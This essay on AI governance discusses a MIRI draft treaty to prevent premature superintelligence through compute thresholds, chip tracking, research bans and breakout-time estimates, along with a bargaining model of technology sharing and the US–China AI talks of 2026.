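Nobody can verify a general promise to stop improving AI, so a treaty would have to limit things that inspectors can count or measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft of such a treaty. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which the team thinks could take decades.

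### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no approval. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

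Inspectors can look for the chips a training run needs, because they can't see the run itself from outside. The draft would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored building. The American export rule of November 2026 applies only above the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

By a rough calculation, 16 chips would need about five years to use 10^24 FLOP if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. Breaking the upper limit in secret would therefore take many more chips, or many small clusters linked together. But the same 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so inspectors would miss some of the training that is supposed to need permission.

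New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track, and some are already missing from official records because smugglers moved them. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to search for them using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

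Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owners are running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking. Telling the two uses apart may have become harder, because in trial-and-error training a model spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers.

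### How better methods weaken a limit

A limit on compute protects less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous model would need 100 times the compute that the treaty allows. Better methods would close that gap in:

years until the limit fails = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

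| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit stays the same | Research ban halves the speed of progress | Limit falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | Never |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

Only the threefold rate in the table comes from past measurements, and it is uncertain. Amodei has estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, which would give 3.3 years. The sixfold and sixtyfold rates are assumptions about faster research. At the sixtyfold rate, developers would make as much progress in one year as they made in nearly four years in the past, which might happen if AI systems took over most of the research.

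Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like it at the start of a pause would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. But progress might slow during a pause even without a research ban, because investors would lose interest and researchers could not test their ideas on large models.

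The factor of 100 may be too small, because it would put the danger at 10^26 FLOP, and the largest American models have probably passed that without becoming superintelligent. Each further factor of ten would add about two years at the threefold rate.

Lowering the limit every year could offset better methods, but inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually it would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they don't want anyone to try.

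### Restricting research

They therefore also propose banning some research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". The ban would cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade inspection. It would not cover narrower uses such as self-driving cars.

A research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Inspectors can look for a reactor's heat and fuel supply, but researchers can develop a new training method with a whiteboard and a few chips. During the nuclear test moratorium, weapon designers kept doing calculations, and outsiders couldn't tell what they had found. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them.

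Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their ordinary intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These checks would work better against a company than against a government that can silence its scientists. They would be less useful if AI systems did more of the research, because fewer people would need to know about a secret project.

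The ban could be useful even if it were imperfect. If methods improved threefold a year without it, a ban that halved the speed of progress would double the time before the limit failed. If AI was already producing sixtyfold improvements, the same ban would add only about a year.

Critics of long pauses fear that enforcing them would require something like a worldwide police state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that a company or government that controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse. They also argue that narrow legal powers and shared control could reduce the danger. Their reply persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher and colleagues also admit that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, the industry would lose money and secrets might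 be exposed to inspectors.

### Breakout time for AI

An AI treaty could borrow the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. Its limits would depend on how long a skilled team that broke the rules would need to get from the permitted models to a dangerous one.

Part of that time is easy to calculate:

training time = compute the dangerous model needs ÷ compute the violator's chips can do per month

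If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP and each chip is as fast as in the earlier example, 100,000 chips could train it in about a month, 10,000 in nine and a half months and 1,000 in nearly eight years. A treaty would have to limit each country to about 8,000 such chips to keep the training time above a year. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third after a year, the limit would have to fall to about 2,600.

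Chips in monitored buildings count towards this total, because a government can expel the inspectors and use the chips. According to an estimate that Amodei passed on, DeepSeek alone had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, enough to train such a model in two months if they were all H100s. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, and think that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But they prefer to keep the chips so that people can use today's AI, and to rely on inspection and the threat of punishment.

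A real breakout would take longer than the training run, since the team would also have to prepare data and test its methods, though it could do some of this secretly in advance. It could also be faster than calculated, because the team could start from an existing model. A good AI model can help researchers build a better one, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model might therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

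Since such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, cautious negotiators would aim for a breakout time of two or three years. If the true figure were one year, governments would still have some time to act, whereas a treaty designed for one year might leave them with four months.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models, and they could tighten either limit if someone published a better training method. The most drastic measure would be to delete the weights of the strongest models, so that a violator would have to start from a weaker one. But a weights file fits on a few disks, and neither side could prove that it had kept no copy. And no one could delete the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

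Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to pause AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, or one that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The draft dates from November 2025, and Amodei's account of the following summer suggests that AI was already speeding up AI research.

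### Preventing an invention or preventing copies

Another argument for stopping early is that preventing an invention may be easier than stopping people from copying it. New technology usually comes from a few places that have the right people, money and suppliers. If strict rules close one of them, the work often stops, because such places are hard to build and countries that defy international rules seldom attract the best researchers. Once the technology exists, others can see its value and learn from its design.

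Civil nuclear power fits this argument. From the late 1970s, strict regulation helped make new reactors too expensive to build in the United States. Other countries did not rush to develop new types, and most reactors they build today use designs more than fifty years old.

But no country thought its survival depended on having the best power station. The hydrogen bomb is a closer comparison, and Soviet physicists were already working on two designs before Truman decided to build one. Rethink Priorities guessed that keeping GPT-3 secret would have gained only about six months. At least two countries could now make the next invention in AI, so all of them would have to hold back. If they agree to stop early, they won't have to recall a file that people have already copied.

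### Trading technology for restraint

A follower needs to gain something from a deal that leaves it behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a mathematical model to examine whether a leader could share some of its technology in return for the follower's restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a bargain of this kind by offering civil nuclear help to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

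In the model, two countries compete to be first to reach a very powerful form of AI. Research succeeds partly by chance, and some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both sides. Each country decides how to act in each period. The leader may share some of its knowledge, and the follower can agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology as long as the sharing continues.

Money works less well than shared knowledge as a way to get the follower to stop racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer catch up. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and go on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

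Whether the leader and follower can avoid a race also depends on the size of the gap between them. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the follower to stay out if the follower is far enough behind. When small advances bring more benefit and the prize for finishing first is also large, the two can avoid a race only if the follower is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, they can reach a bargain only if the gap is neither very small nor very large.

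This result conflicts with the wish Qian found in Washington for a larger lead, because a larger lead could leave Americans with no reason to offer China anything.

Stafford and Trager also found that such deals can survive imperfect monitoring. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, which reduces the benefit of cheating. But they did not study how governments would measure the knowledge exchanged. It would be hard to find AI methods that are valuable enough to trade but don't help build the forbidden model. Critics of civil nuclear aid made a similar complaint, even though reactors are easier to tell apart from bombs than safe training methods are from dangerous ones.

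### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At a summit in Washington that week, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

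Xi said that China and the United States had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control and should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

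The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Six days later the American government restricted the renting of chips abroad, and China objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous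 Chinese models.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to people. Bessent's version of the new agreement covers many more operations than that. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

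Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

None of these steps limits chips, training or research. The incident channel may help governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it won't reveal a secret training run, because nobody would report one. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness, since arms control has usually grown in stages. The September and November agreements could be that start if the two governments then exchange information that each can check.

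Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty between the United States and China alone would gain limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years, although it might need much longer to reach superintelligence. They expect most countries to join if both powers lead, partly in return for security and access to AI. For countries that refuse, they propose bans on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally other ways of disrupting those countries' AI work.

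Export bans would probably work better here than they did against centrifuges, because making the most advanced chips requires ASML's machines. A country that already had a large stock of chips and downloaded model weights would be harder to stop. Attacking its data centres might delay it, but inspectors can lose access afterwards, as they did after the strikes on Iran.

Countries other than the United States and China also want a say in the rules. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami, and *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr article relaying a Politico report, says Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to negotiate an international "pact" on AI safety. Few people know what the pact would contain. British officials plan to start with private talks because they need both American and Chinese approval. Burnham hopes to have an agreement ready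 for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.
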